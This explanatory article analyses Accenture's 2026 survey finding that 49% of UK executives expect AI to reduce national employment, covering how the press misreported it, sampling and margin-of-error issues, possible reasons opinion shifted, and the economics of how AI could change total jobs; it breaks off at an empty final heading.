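# Accenture's 2026 finding that 49% of UK executives expect AI to reduce national employment

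## What did Accenture find, and how was it reported?

In April 2026 the consultancy Accenture reported that 49% of UK executives expect artificial intelligence to reduce national employment over the next decade, up from about one-third in 2024. The figure comes from *Generating impact*, Accenture's study of why British organisations have so far gained little from AI. The finding takes up two sentences of the 47-page document, but newspapers put it in their headlines.

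Accenture is a Dublin-based company that advises other organisations on technology and often runs it for them. Its *Fact Sheet* reports revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026 and about 814,000 staff. Generative AI work made up $5.9 billion of its $80.6 billion in new orders in fiscal 2025. In October 2026 The Irish Times, in *Will Dublin-headquartered Accenture survive or thrive in the age of AI?*, described the company as betting that clients will need its help to roll out AI.

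This commercial interest shows most in the report's recommendations, where Accenture urges organisations to redesign their work around AI, the kind of project it is paid to run. Accenture has less obvious reason to inflate the 49%. A consultancy that wants clients to adopt AI gains little by telling them it will reduce national employment, although a figure that makes AI look powerful does little harm to its business.

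Accenture published the report on 20 April 2026 as a sequel to one from 2024. Workers have taken up AI quickly, and 18% of employees now use generative AI daily, three times the 2024 share, but their employers have seen much less benefit. To find out why, Accenture surveyed executives and, with the polling company YouGov, employees in February and March 2026. It also updated its economic modelling and analysed around 30 million job adverts.

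Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. A customer service worker might ask it to draft a reply to a complaint, then decide what to do with the draft. Agentic AI plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using other software. Given the same complaint, it might look up the order, work out that the company owes a refund, issue the refund through the payment system and update the customer's record. Accenture says generative tools mostly read a company's data, while agents also write to it. The difference matters a lot for employment, because a person still has to act on a draft but may not have to do anything after an agent issues a refund.

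Accenture raised its estimate of the share of UK working hours in which AI could play some part from 47% in 2024 to 82% in 2026, partly because of the spread of AI agents. Part of the increase probably reflects a wider definition. The 2024 estimate covered tasks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could automate or assist, while the 2026 estimate covers "digital and physical" AI. Neither estimate measures jobs at risk, since both include hours in which AI would only help. Accenture found evidence that people already use AI for tasks that fill 21% of working hours.

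### Net losses, displacement, and whose jobs

Net job losses are the fall in total employment after jobs created are set against jobs lost. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to AI, not counting new jobs. For example, if AI eliminates 80 of a country's 1,000 jobs over ten years, displacement is 80. New jobs also appear over those years, some in supervising AI and others in businesses that cheaper services have helped to grow. If there are 50 new jobs, the country ends up with 970 jobs and net job losses of 30. If there are 90, it ends up with 1,010 jobs, a net gain of 10, even though 80 people lost the jobs they had.

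Someone can therefore expect a lot of displacement but no net job losses. Accenture's 49% figure is about total employment, since it counts executives who expect AI to "reduce national employment". Accenture then blurs this distinction by warning that leaders who think displacement is inevitable have less reason to invest in their workers.

An executive can expect AI to reduce national employment, and so count towards Accenture's 49%, without planning to dismiss anyone at her own firm. Suppose the 1,000 jobs belong to five firms of 200 people each. The head of one firm expects AI to win it customers from the other four, so that it grows to 210 people while each rival shrinks to 180. She expects her own firm to gain 10 jobs, but national employment to fall by 70, from 1,000 to 930.

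### The finding in context

Accenture also reported that 70% of executives expect AI to drive higher productivity. In the predecessor study, *Generating growth* (2024), 67% expected productivity to rise. If these figures are taken at face value, executives were about as optimistic about productivity in 2026 as they had been eighteen months earlier, but much more pessimistic about jobs. A new belief that AI makes workers more productive does not seem to explain the change.

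In 2024, Accenture charted what executives and employees expected for productivity, economic growth, digital inclusion, economic equality and social mobility, but mentioned employment only in passing. The one-third figure now used as the starting point of the trend comes from the 2026 report.

The other 51% presumably include executives who expect no change or don't know, as well as any who expect more jobs. Accenture does not break them down. It also does not say how large a fall the 49% expect. Elsewhere in the report, Accenture notes that almost twice as many employees as executives expect a "significant decrease" in jobs. The phrase suggests that respondents chose from graded answers. If so, the 49% includes both executives who expect a slight fall and those who expect a large one.

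The 49% figure also covers only the UK. Accenture published a separate Irish edition, *Generating Impact*, on 12 May 2026 (the date is from ThinkBusiness' *Ireland yet to feel full productivity lift from AI*, 2026). In Ireland, 39% of executives expected a smaller national workforce, the same share as in 2024. Seven in ten expected higher productivity, as in the UK. Executives in the two countries appear to have similar hopes for productivity but different views about jobs, though the comparison is loose because the 2026 sample included only 57 Irish executives.

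Executives reported much more modest effects so far. Of those surveyed, 46% told Accenture that AI has had little or no positive effect on profit and loss. Nearly a third (31%) thought that stopping AI tomorrow would have no material effect on their operations, while a quarter thought some critical processes would slow down significantly and 3% thought some core operations would fail. 44% believed that at least some of their AI budget is wasted, and 23% could not estimate whether the spending works.

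Accenture also sorted organisations into four stages of AI maturity. Only 10% are in the top stage, the "Scalers", which have embedded AI in their operations, spread it across several business areas and get substantial measurable value from it. The largest group, at 48%, has AI in production and has begun to build it into its workflows, but does not get material value from it across the enterprise as a whole. Of the executives surveyed, 58% thought their organisation was not ready to connect AI agents to its core systems, and 7% considered their workforce fully prepared for agentic AI.

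The 49% is therefore a judgement about a technology that most of these organisations have hardly used. Executives may be extrapolating from product demonstrations and news stories, having seen little effect in their own accounts. Or the effect on jobs may be small so far because adoption is shallow, and they may be right to expect more later. It would help to know whether the executives who see no effect today are the same ones who expect job losses, but Accenture does not report this.

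Executives who see cost reduction as AI's greatest future benefit outnumber those who see revenue growth by two to one. This is one hint about why many expect AI to reduce employment, since a leader who wants AI mainly to cut costs will easily imagine other leaders doing the same. Accenture thinks this emphasis on costs is misplaced. In its model of 17 industries, the potential revenue gain is more than twice the labour costs that companies could save or avoid. These figures are upper bounds for the average large UK company with AI at full maturity. They don't show whether employment would fall, since a company can raise its revenue and still employ fewer people.

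### How the number travelled

Accenture left the 49% out of its own publicity. Its press release of 20 April, *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale* (2026), opens with the finding that only one in ten organisations has scaled AI. The release includes the 46% who see little effect on profit and loss, the 82% of working hours and the 7% with a fully prepared workforce, but nothing on national employment. Accenture's *Generating Impact* (2026), the web page that accompanies the report, also omits the figure. Its key points concern slow execution, obstacles to scaling and the 3% of organisations that are fully ready for agentic AI. This is not necessarily concealment, as the figure appears on page 14 of the report. Accenture was launching an argument about growth, and it would have been awkward to open with a forecast of fewer jobs.

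The news agency Bloomberg, with which Accenture had shared the report, chose differently. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran Bloomberg's story the same day as *Half of UK executives think AI will mean fewer jobs*. The story is the source of the phrase "net job losses across the economy", which is a sound paraphrase because a fall in national employment already takes new jobs into account. Bloomberg's claim that around half of business leaders "fear" these losses is less accurate, because Accenture reported what they expect. Some may fear the losses, but given how many put cost reduction first, others may welcome a smaller wage bill.

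Bloomberg also wrote that the 2,085 employees and 510 executives were "across the UK and Northern Ireland". Northern Ireland is part of the UK, and Bloomberg should have named the Republic of Ireland, home to 194 of the employees and 57 of the executives. The error doesn't affect the 49% figure, which Accenture reports separately from the Irish result, but that figure covers only the UK executives, not all 510.

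By 21 April the story had drifted further. ThePrint's *The end of the internship?* (2026), an Indian news site's account of the Bloomberg story, has several things that Accenture never found:

- Accenture asked executives whether they expect AI to reduce demand for entry-level roles. In ThePrint's version AI is "increasingly replacing" those roles already.
- Bloomberg's reporter had called youth unemployment a "pressing problem" for Keir Starmer, then prime minister. ThePrint put the words in Starmer's mouth and presented them as a warning about AI.
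- The 17 industries in Accenture's economic model became the 17 industries that the survey covered.
- The share of employees who use generative AI daily had tripled. ThePrint had almost a fifth of employees using three times as much of it.

None of these is outrageous on its own, but together they make a poll of opinion about the next ten years read like a report of something already happening.

The 49% is a share of executives, not a forecast that 49% of jobs will go. The figure would be the same whether those executives expected the country to lose one job in a thousand or one in three. Accenture describes its respondents as business executives from medium-sized and large organisations, a much broader group than chief executives. The British business magazine Raconteur uses "executives" in its article but "CEOs" in the article's web address.

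### Skills in job adverts are not jobs

Raconteur drew too optimistic a conclusion from Accenture's data. Its article argued that the evidence on AI and jobs is less bleak than the 49% suggests, based partly on Accenture's chart of skills in job adverts. It concluded from the chart that AI is "already having a net positive impact on total job numbers". The chart cannot support that conclusion because it contains no figures for the number of jobs.

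Accenture built the chart from job adverts collected by Lightcast, which sells labour market data. The adverts cover 1,821 occupations, and the skills they mention are sorted into groups such as people management or writing and editing. For each group, Accenture counted the occupations in which more than 5% of adverts mention at least one skill from that group, then compared the counts for 2023 and 2025. The count rose by 162 occupations for people management and by 151 for AI and machine learning. It fell by 84 for basic technical knowledge and by 65 for language competency.

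The chart shows the ten largest rises and the ten largest falls. Raconteur added up the rises (1,149) and the falls (473) and interpreted the surplus as job growth.

A hypothetical example shows the problem. In 2023 employers post 1,000 adverts for marketing managers, and 40 (4%) mention people management. In 2025 they post only 500, and 30 (6%) mention it. Demand for marketing managers has halved, and fewer adverts ask for people management. But because the share that mention it has risen above 5%, Accenture's count for people management increases by one, which also raises Raconteur's sum.

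The same occupation can then be counted again. If adverts for marketing managers also pass the threshold for AI, business strategy and quality assurance, this shrinking occupation adds four to the 1,149. Because the chart counts occupations repeatedly, the 2023 counts for its twenty groups of skills add up to 11,937, more than six times the number of occupations in the data.

The falls don't measure jobs lost either. An occupation drops out of a count when employers stop mentioning a skill, which they may do because they no longer need it or because they now take it for granted. Accenture links the decline in "office productivity technology" to word processors and spreadsheets, but an employer can stop asking for spreadsheet skills without cutting a job. The chart also leaves out every group of skills outside the two top tens, so the difference between 1,149 and 473 is not a complete count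 of the changes in skill mentions.

A count of the adverts themselves would have been closer to what Raconteur wanted, but still some way off, because many vacancies replace someone who has left. Even a real rise in employment between 2023 and 2025 would not show that AI had caused it. Tania Bowers of the Association of Professional Staffing Companies, a trade body for recruiters, told the magazine that AI's effect on jobs is hard to isolate while the labour market is also absorbing the aftermath of the pandemic and two wars. Raconteur's broader case also draws on a European Central Bank survey of firms, which has to be judged separately from the chart.

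The chart is evidence that employers are asking for different skills. More occupations now call for managing people, working with AI, complying with regulation and checking quality, and fewer call for basic technical knowledge, languages, or writing and editing. The Irish edition shows much the same pattern, with the largest rise in AI and machine learning and the four largest falls in the same four groups of skills as in the UK. Accenture attributes the change to AI, which it says "is already reshaping demand for skills". That is close to self-evident for the AI skills. For the others it is only a plausible guess, because comparing two years cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened between them, and it is not obvious why AI would have made more employers ask for teaching.

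## How reliable is the 49%, and did opinion really shift?

British executives probably became more pessimistic about AI and jobs between 2024 and 2026, but the size of the change is uncertain. Chance alone cannot explain a rise from one-third to 49%. A change in the kind of executive who took part could explain some of it, but Accenture has published too little about the two surveys to show how much.

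### The two surveys

In February and March 2026, Accenture surveyed 510 executives: 395 in Great Britain, 58 in Northern Ireland and 57 in the Republic of Ireland. Its executive results cover only Great Britain unless Accenture states otherwise, so the 49% probably represents about 194 of the 395 executives there. Northern Ireland has less than 3% of the UK's population but supplied 13% of the UK respondents, which may be why Accenture left it out of the main results.

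Accenture puts the share of executives who name data security as a barrier to AI at 41% in its report but 39% on its web page, where it gives no base. Adding the Northern Irish respondents could explain the gap. If the 49% has the same ambiguity, it might be off by a percentage point or two, which matters little.

For the earlier survey, Accenture worked with the polling company YouGov to question 1,085 UK executives in July and August 2024. Their organisations ranged from small businesses to large corporations, and 55% had an annual turnover below £500 million. The sample covered 19 industries and, according to Accenture's *UK Has Potential to Nearly Double Economic Growth* (2024), both the public and private sectors.

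| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | July–August | February–March |
| Base | 1,085 (UK) | 395 (Great Britain) |
| Pollster | YouGov | Not named |
| Organisations | Small to large | Medium-sized and large |
| Technology | Generative AI | AI |
| Expect lower national employment | About one-third | 49% |

### What chance can explain

Two surveys of the same population will give slightly different results because different people happen to take part. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for this. At the usual 95% confidence level, if a pollster repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share.

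For a share *p* and a base of *n* people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For 2026, that is 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 395), or 4.9 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be between 44% and 54%, so it is unclear whether most executives expect AI to reduce national employment. For 2024, with one-third of 1,085 people, the margin is 2.8 points.

The rise between the surveys is about 16 points, with a margin of error of √(4.9² + 2.8²), or 5.7 points. The true rise would then lie between about 10 and 21 points. The margin is larger than either survey's own because chance affects both surveys, but smaller than their sum because the two errors will often partly cancel. If executives had not changed their minds at all, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million pairs of surveys.

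All of this assumes random sampling, in which every executive in the country has the same chance of taking part. Business surveys rarely work that way. Pollsters mostly approach people who have already agreed to answer surveys, then give some answers more weight to make up for underrepresented groups. This weighting widens the true margins, and Accenture does not say how much of it there was. If weighting made each sample only as informative as a random one half the size, the margin on the rise would grow to about 8 points and the interval would run from 8 to 24, still well above zero.

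### A different mix of firms

The margin of error does not account for differences between the kinds of executives surveyed in 2024 and 2026. The 2024 sample included small firms, while Accenture describes the 2026 sample as having "a strong spread across the mid-market and large enterprise". Accenture does not give the firms' turnover for 2026, but that sample seems to include few small firms.

This could raise the result without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in both years 20% of executives at small firms and 42% of those at larger firms expect AI to reduce national employment. In 2024 a pollster surveys 1,000 executives, 400 of them at small firms. The pollster finds that 80 of the 400 and 252 of the other 600 expect a fall, for a total of 332, or 33%. In 2026 the pollster surveys only executives at larger firms and gets 42%, nine points higher.

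These numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible, since larger firms expect bigger cuts in other employer surveys. Views of AI also varied with firm size in Accenture's 2024 survey, where 86% of executives at small and medium-sized businesses were satisfied with their return on generative AI, compared with 75% at large corporations. If the gap on jobs were also 11 points, dropping 400 small-firm executives out of every 1,000 would raise the result by about four points.

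The gap between larger and small firms would have to be much bigger to explain the whole rise. If small firms again made up 400 in every 1,000, 49% of executives at larger firms would have had to expect job losses in 2024, but only 10% at small firms. Accenture does not say how many small firms were in that sample. Even if all the organisations with a turnover below £500 million, 55% of the total, had dropped out of the sample by 2026, the split would have to be 49% against about 20%. That assumption greatly overstates the change, because plenty of medium-sized firms turn over less than £500 million. The change in firm size may well account for a few points of the rise, but it is hard to see how it could account for most of it.

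Other differences are harder to assess. Accenture lists 19 industries for 2024 but none for 2026, and does not say whether the later sample included the public sector. Neither report defines "executive". A finance director and a head of IT may expect AI to affect jobs quite differently, so a change in the mix of roles surveyed could also move the figure.

Accenture asked both samples a question that has little to do with jobs, which allows a rough check on whether the two groups were similar. The question was what stops executives' organisations from getting more value from AI. Of the nine barriers charted for both years, eight moved by seven points or less, while data security rose from 29% to 41%. If the 2026 respondents had been a very different group, more of these answers would probably have jumped. The share expecting lower employment moved further than any of the nine.

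### Were they all executives?

The pollster may have changed as well. Accenture names YouGov for both of its 2024 surveys and for the 2026 survey of employees. In its press release for the 2026 report, Accenture calls the executive poll "a separate survey" and doesn't say who ran it. It may still have been YouGov, or Accenture may have bought the sample from another firm or used its own contacts.

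How a survey recruits executives matters. Executives are rare and busy, so many business surveys find them through paid online panels, whose members answer surveys for small rewards. Members usually state their own job, and some learn that claiming to be a senior manager gets them into more surveys, or better-paid ones.

A few people who lie about their jobs can badly distort a survey of executives. If a panel of 10,000 people includes 200 real executives, and only 2% of the other 9,800 pretend to be executives, then 196 of the 396 "executives" are fake, which is almost half. Panel companies try to prevent this by verifying identities, asking questions that only a real manager could answer, and removing people who contradict themselves. Accenture does not say whether it used a panel or what checks it made.

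Impostors would probably make the result gloomier, because most would be ordinary employees, who are more likely than executives to expect a "significant decrease" in jobs. That difference is mildly reassuring, though, because the two groups' answers ought to be more alike if half of the executive sample were really employees. Impostors are even less of a concern for the trend, which they would distort only if their share of the sample had changed between 2024 and 2026.

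### What Accenture has not published

Accenture has not published the wording of the employment question for either year. The best clue is in its 2024 Irish edition, which charts what executives expected from the widespread use of AI and includes a row for national employment that the UK edition lacks. Among Irish executives, 39% expected a decrease and 30% an increase. The remaining 31% presumably expected no change or did not know.

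In its 2026 Irish report, Accenture describes the same 39% as the share who "believed AI would shrink the national workforce". It uses almost identical words for the British one-third. The British question therefore probably took the same form, and the one-third probably comes from answers Accenture collected in 2024 but did not chart.

The Irish chart also shows how much a single answer can leave out. Irish employees were about as likely as executives to expect a fall in national employment (41% against 39%), but only 14% of employees expected a rise, compared with 30% of executives, so employees were much more pessimistic overall. For UK executives in 2026, only the 49% is available. Another 35% might expect more jobs, which would mean executives were divided, or only 5% might, which would mean there were few optimists. The available figures also don't show whether the rise to 49% since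 2024 came from optimists who changed their minds or from people who previously had no view.

Accenture hasn't published the split between slight and significant decreases for Britain either. In Ireland, 14% of executives expected a significant decrease in 2026. If this figure and the 39% come from the same question, a little over a third of the Irish executives who expected a decrease expected a significant one. The same proportion in Britain would mean that about 18% of executives expect a significant decrease and 31% a slight one. This is only a guess, because the Irish 14% amounts to eight people.

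The technology in the question may have changed. The 2024 UK chart refers to "gen AI", while the 2026 result concerns AI in general, which includes agents and robots. An executive who always thought that warehouse robots would reduce employment but chatbots would not could have predicted no fall in 2024 and a fall in 2026 without changing her mind. But the Irish version of the 2024 chart uses only the term "AI", so it is unclear which term respondents saw that year.

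The time frame may also have changed. Accenture's 49% refers to employment "over the next decade", but the 2024 UK report refers only to long-term impact. If the ten-year limit was new, it would have lowered the 2026 figure by excluding anyone who expects job losses only after 2036. In that case, opinion shifted more than it appears to have.

### Evidence that opinion moved

The share of executives who expect higher productivity rose from 67% to 70%, but the margin of error on that rise is about five points, so there may have been no change. If the 2026 sample had been more pessimistic about AI in general, its answers on productivity should have been more pessimistic too.

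The other published answers about jobs became more pessimistic. The share of executives who expected AI to increase demand for entry-level roles fell from 40% to 15%, and the share who expected it to reduce demand rose from 22% to 37%. A different mix of firms could explain this only if the executives who dropped out had been much more hopeful about jobs but no less hopeful about productivity. That is possible, but a real change of opinion about jobs is a simpler explanation.

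Employees' views moved in the same direction. In 2026, 31% of UK employees expected their job to become unrecognisable or disappear completely by the end of the decade, which Accenture says is twice the share eighteen months earlier. This trend is better supported than the executives' because YouGov ran both employee surveys and the samples were much larger, at 3,752 UK workers in 2024 and 1,891 in 2026. The margin of error on the 31% is about two percentage points.

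The employee question, though, concerns the respondent's own job, while the 49% concerns the whole country. It also groups jobs that become unrecognisable with jobs that disappear. A bookkeeper who spends 2030 checking entries made by software may find her job unrecognisable, but she is still employed. Among the 31%, nearly four in five (79%) think they will probably learn new skills and 55% think they will probably move to a different occupation, so most seem to expect to keep working in some form.

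Employees, like the executives, seem to have changed their minds about work in particular, rather than simply becoming more frightened of AI. When Accenture asked them for the first thing that "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, fears of a robot revolution were much less common than in 2024, and practical worries about quality and reliability had largely replaced them.

The main evidence against a real shift in opinion is that the share of Irish executives expecting AI to reduce national employment stayed at 39%, although they saw the same advances in AI as British executives. But the survey included only 128 Irish executives in 2024 and 57 in 2026, so the change has a margin of error of about 15 points. The Irish figures are compatible with a rise nearly as large as the British one or with a large fall. The share of Irish executives expecting lower demand for entry-level roles rose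 from 21% to 37%, almost exactly as it did among British executives.

If the change in firm size accounts for four points of the British rise, about 12 points remain, give or take six for chance. The four points are a guess, and the change of technology in the question could have added a few more points to the rise. Still, several distortions would all have to have inflated the rise to explain all of it.

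### Why might executives have changed their minds?

Accenture did not ask executives for their reasons, so the four possible explanations below rest on timing and on the executives' other answers.

**AI agents** could explain the shift, and the timing fits well. In 2024 Accenture still listed agents among the trends for the coming year. By 2026 it was reporting that the length and complexity of the tasks agents can do by themselves had doubled about every seven months, a rate that implies roughly a sixfold increase between the two surveys. An executive who has watched an agent complete a task without help has a new reason to think that companies will need fewer people.

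Agents could have changed executives' opinion about jobs without much changing the share who expect higher productivity, because the 67% and 70% count everyone who expects a rise, however small. Take an executive who expects the country's output to grow by 10% over the decade. If she thinks output per worker will rise by 5%, she should expect employment to grow by nearly 5%. If agents persuade her that output per worker will rise by 20%, she should expect employment to fall by about 8%. She expects higher productivity both times, so the share could stay steady even if executives came to expect much more productivity growth.

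Most executives can't have learned this from experience, since few of their organisations were ready for agents. Accenture could test the explanation with its existing data by comparing the Scalers, its most advanced group, with organisations still running pilots. If agents are the reason, the executives who know them best should have the firmest views about jobs, whether they expect AI to reduce employment or increase it.

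Executives' preference for cutting costs over raising revenue helps explain why so many expect job losses, but it doesn't explain well why the number rose. In 2024, three out of five executives already put cost-cutting automation ahead of investments that would help people do their jobs better, yet only a third expected national employment to fall. The desire to cut costs seems to predate the rise, although better technology may have made those cuts look more achievable.

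The Irish results weakly support a link between focusing on cost reduction and expecting a smaller workforce. Fewer executives in Ireland than in the UK expected a smaller workforce, and the gap between those naming cost reduction (37%) and revenue growth (26%) was narrower than the UK's two to one. But only 57 Irish executives responded, so those percentages represent about 21 and 15 people.

News of layoffs could easily affect what executives expect for national employment, because they know their own firms' plans but rely largely on the news for everyone else's. Raconteur's *Half of UK CEOs expect AI to cut jobs* names Meta, Snap, Oracle, Block, Atlassian and Salesforce as companies that were shedding staff while investing heavily in AI. However, Raconteur published its list after Accenture had finished its survey, and some of the cuts may have come too late to influence the answers. All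 six are also technology companies from outside Britain, so they are a poor guide to what a British retailer or insurer will do.

Executives may have blamed AI for a job market that was weak for other reasons. When The Star covered the survey in April 2026, it reported that the share of 16- to 24-year-olds out of work was the highest in a decade, and attributed this partly to steep employment costs, which higher payroll taxes had raised. In October, The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) referred to Britain's "jobless growth". An executive who sees hiring slow may well agree that AI will reduce employment, even if she would have predicted a fall without it.

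Accenture may be able to test this explanation too. In 2024 it asked executives whether generative AI would raise economic growth, and 60% thought it would. A sharp drop in that share by 2026 would suggest that general gloom was affecting their answers, but if it held steady, as the productivity figure did, the pessimism would look specific to jobs. The 2026 report does not include the share for economic growth.

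Agents are the most likely of the four to have made a large difference, because they are the biggest change in the technology between the surveys and directly affect whether a company still needs a person to do the work. The layoffs and the weak job market probably contributed too. There is no good way to divide the 16 points among them.

### Accenture's own interest

Accenture earns money from AI in more than one way, and these interests sometimes conflict. A forecast of job losses is awkward for its business of selling AI systems and advice, because it may turn employees and politicians against the technology.

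Accenture also sells retraining, and worry about jobs helps sell it. Its LearnVantage platform provides AI courses for companies, and in the 2024 report it stressed that, by executives' estimates, about 20 million UK workers would need new skills. Accenture (2026) also supports the government's AI Skills Boost campaign, which aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. The 49% appears in a passage that criticises organisations for doing too little to retrain people, where a large and fast-growing number strengthens the argument.

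There is no sign that Accenture altered any result, and it published several that are unflattering to both AI and its clients, such as executives' doubts about their own AI spending. Its interests are more likely to have affected which results it published. In 2024 its message was that generative AI could add up to £736 billion a year to the UK economy, and it left the employment answers out of the UK chart, although it included the Irish ones in the Irish edition. In 2026 its message included the need to retrain workers, and it published the earlier UK figure of one-third as the start of a worrying trend. Lack of space could explain the omission, and news value the later publication. Publishing the full tables for both years would remove most of the doubt.

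## How could AI reduce the total number of jobs?

AI reduces the total number of jobs if it raises output per worker by more than it raises output. Employment is output divided by output per worker, so for small changes:

employment growth ≈ output growth − growth in output per worker

An executive who expects output to grow by 10% over the decade should therefore expect employment to fall if she thinks output per worker will grow by more than that, and to rise if she thinks it will grow by less. The formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. But it does show that executives were not contradicting themselves when 70% told Accenture they expected higher productivity and 49% said they expected lower employment. Anyone who expects both must think output will grow more slowly than productivity.

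*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise their own firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years and cut employment by 0.7%. The researchers estimate the corresponding rise in output at 0.8%, a little over half of what the firms would need to keep all their staff.

### Lost tasks, extra demand and new tasks

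*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains why output might or might not keep up by dividing work into tasks, such as checking an invoice or calming an angry customer. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). The machine also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken over. This is the productivity effect.

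New tasks can also appear in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning they perform better relative to machines than they do in other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect because it brings labour back into production.

Suppose an insurer has 100 people handling claims, with ten people on each of ten tasks. AI takes over two of the tasks and displaces 20 people. Lower premiums then bring in 10% more customers, so the other eight tasks need 88 people instead of 80. If the insurer needs eight people to oversee the AI and deal with customers who dispute its decisions, it ends up with a staff of 96, but if it needs 20, it ends up with 108.

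The effect on jobs also depends on how much money the AI saves. A system that costs almost as much as the staff it replaces still displaces 20 people, but it barely lowers premiums. If it brings in only 1% more customers, the other eight tasks need 81 people. Economists call systems like this "so-so" technologies, and they can be worse for employment than excellent ones.

Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. If automation cuts that share from 60% to 54%, output has to rise by 11% to keep total wages the same. New tasks for workers raise the share again. This calculation doesn't show whether a fall in total wages would mean fewer workers or lower pay.

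New tasks do not automatically make up for lost ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied why US employment had grown more slowly in the three decades before their paper, a period that predates generative AI. They found that automation was displacing workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks were adding less work than before and productivity was growing more slowly.

Accenture names three roles that AI is creating: supervisors who monitor AI agents, auditors who check that algorithms comply with company policy, and "workflow orchestrators" who design how people and AI work together. It doesn't estimate how many people will fill these roles, but it says a group of two to five people can already oversee dozens of agents running a whole process. If those agents replaced 30 people, supervising them would create at most five jobs.

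In its 2024 report, Accenture cited a study of the United States which found that 60% of today's roles did not exist in 1940. The figure shows that new kinds of work can become very common over eighty years, but it doesn't show that new roles outnumber the ones that disappeared, or that they arrived in time for the people who had lost their jobs.

### How much more do customers buy?

The productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

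Take an industry with 100 workers in which AI raises output per worker by 25%. If prices fall in step, they fall to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80% of their old level, and sales rise to 1.25^*e* times their old level. Each worker now produces 1.25 times as much, so the industry needs 100 × 1.25^*e* ÷ 1.25 workers, which simplifies to:

workers = 100 × 1.25^(*e* − 1)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Output (100 before AI) | Workers (100 before AI) |
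|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 112 |

The technology is the same in every row. Whether the industry loses 11 workers or gains 12 depends entirely on its customers.

Elasticity can also change as an industry matures. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries and found that automation at first created jobs because demand was highly elastic. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, and cheaper cloth meant they could buy many more. Eventually they had most of the clothes they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only slightly. As productivity kept rising, employment fell. US makers of broadwoven textiles had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that fall.

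Bessen points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that all three industries first added jobs for many decades while their productivity rose very quickly. A nineteenth-century forecast that better looms would mean fewer weavers would have been wrong for decades.

The elasticity probably varies a lot between British services. A company runs its payroll once a month however cheap that becomes, so the elasticity is close to zero and the formula gives 80 workers. Many people would buy more legal advice or private tuition if it cost less. Most patients in the National Health Service (NHS) pay nothing for treatment, so there is no price to cut. Waiting lists suggest the NHS could use any time AI saves to treat more people, but whether it keeps the staff to do so depends on the government's budget.

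The example also optimistically assumes that prices fall as fast as output per worker rises. AI costs money, wages are only part of most companies' costs, and a company with few competitors may keep much of the saving as profit. If the price falls by 10% instead of 20%, then even at an elasticity of 1.5 the industry needs only 94 workers, a loss of six instead of a gain of 12.

### From one firm to the whole country

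A firm can adopt a labour-saving technology, hire more people and still reduce total employment. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large firms that together accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. They became more productive and hired more staff, but they grew at the expense of competitors, and robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

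According to MIT News, hours worked rose by 10.9% at firms that adopted robots, but a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use was associated with a 3.2% drop in employment across an industry. Anyone who surveyed only the adopters would have concluded that robots create jobs.

AI can also create jobs outside the firms that use it. Suppose it allows a car insurer to cut £50 from a premium, and the customer spends the £50 on a meal out. The extra work is at a restaurant, so it does not appear in the insurer's staffing plan. If the insurer keeps the £50 as profit, its shareholders may spend, invest or save it. They tend to be richer than the average customer, and richer people usually spend a smaller share of any extra income. If the £50 goes to a foreign AI supplier, it supports fewer jobs in Britain, at least until a weaker pound helps exporters.

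Adding up firms' plans therefore gives a misleading total, which can be too high or too low. If rival insurers all plan to hire because each expects to win customers from the others, the total is too high. If they all plan to cut staff and the count leaves out restaurants that are hiring, it is too low. Yotzov and colleagues convert their average expected cut of 0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, but they warn that this leaves out new firms, including those yet to open. It also leaves out the jobs that people create by spending higher wages and profits, or the money they save through lower prices.

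Accenture's question about the whole country avoids this problem, but it requires executives to estimate the combined effect across the economy themselves. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives only about their own firms because, they argue, nobody knows enough to predict how AI will affect every part of the economy.

Wages also affect how far job cuts at individual firms reduce national employment. Displaced workers compete for other jobs, which holds down pay and leads some employers to hire people they could not have afforded before. AI could therefore do workers lasting harm through lower pay while hardly changing the number in work. But pay adjusts slowly. The minimum wage limits how far it can fall, and a claims manager with a mortgage will not accept half her salary in the first month of looking. Until wages adjust or she finds something better, employment is lower. Accenture's own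 growth scenarios also depend heavily on how easily displaced workers move into new roles.

Some people who lose their jobs stop looking for work. Unemployment figures count only people who want a job and are searching for one, so they can understate a fall in employment. Suppose 750 people have jobs and 40 are unemployed, and then 20 lose their jobs. If 12 of those 20 retire early or give up looking, unemployment rises by only eight people, from 5.1% to 6.2% of the labour force, although 20 fewer people are working. Others may choose to stop work sooner because their incomes are higher, which would also reduce national employment, though few people would consider that a crisis.

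Britain's population may grow over the next decade, so AI could reduce employment compared with what it would otherwise have been, even if the number of people working still rises. If employment would have risen by a million without AI and rises by 400,000 with it, AI has reduced it by 600,000. Some executives may have had this kind of reduction in mind when they answered Accenture, while others may have meant an actual fall.

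### What the Bank of England can offset

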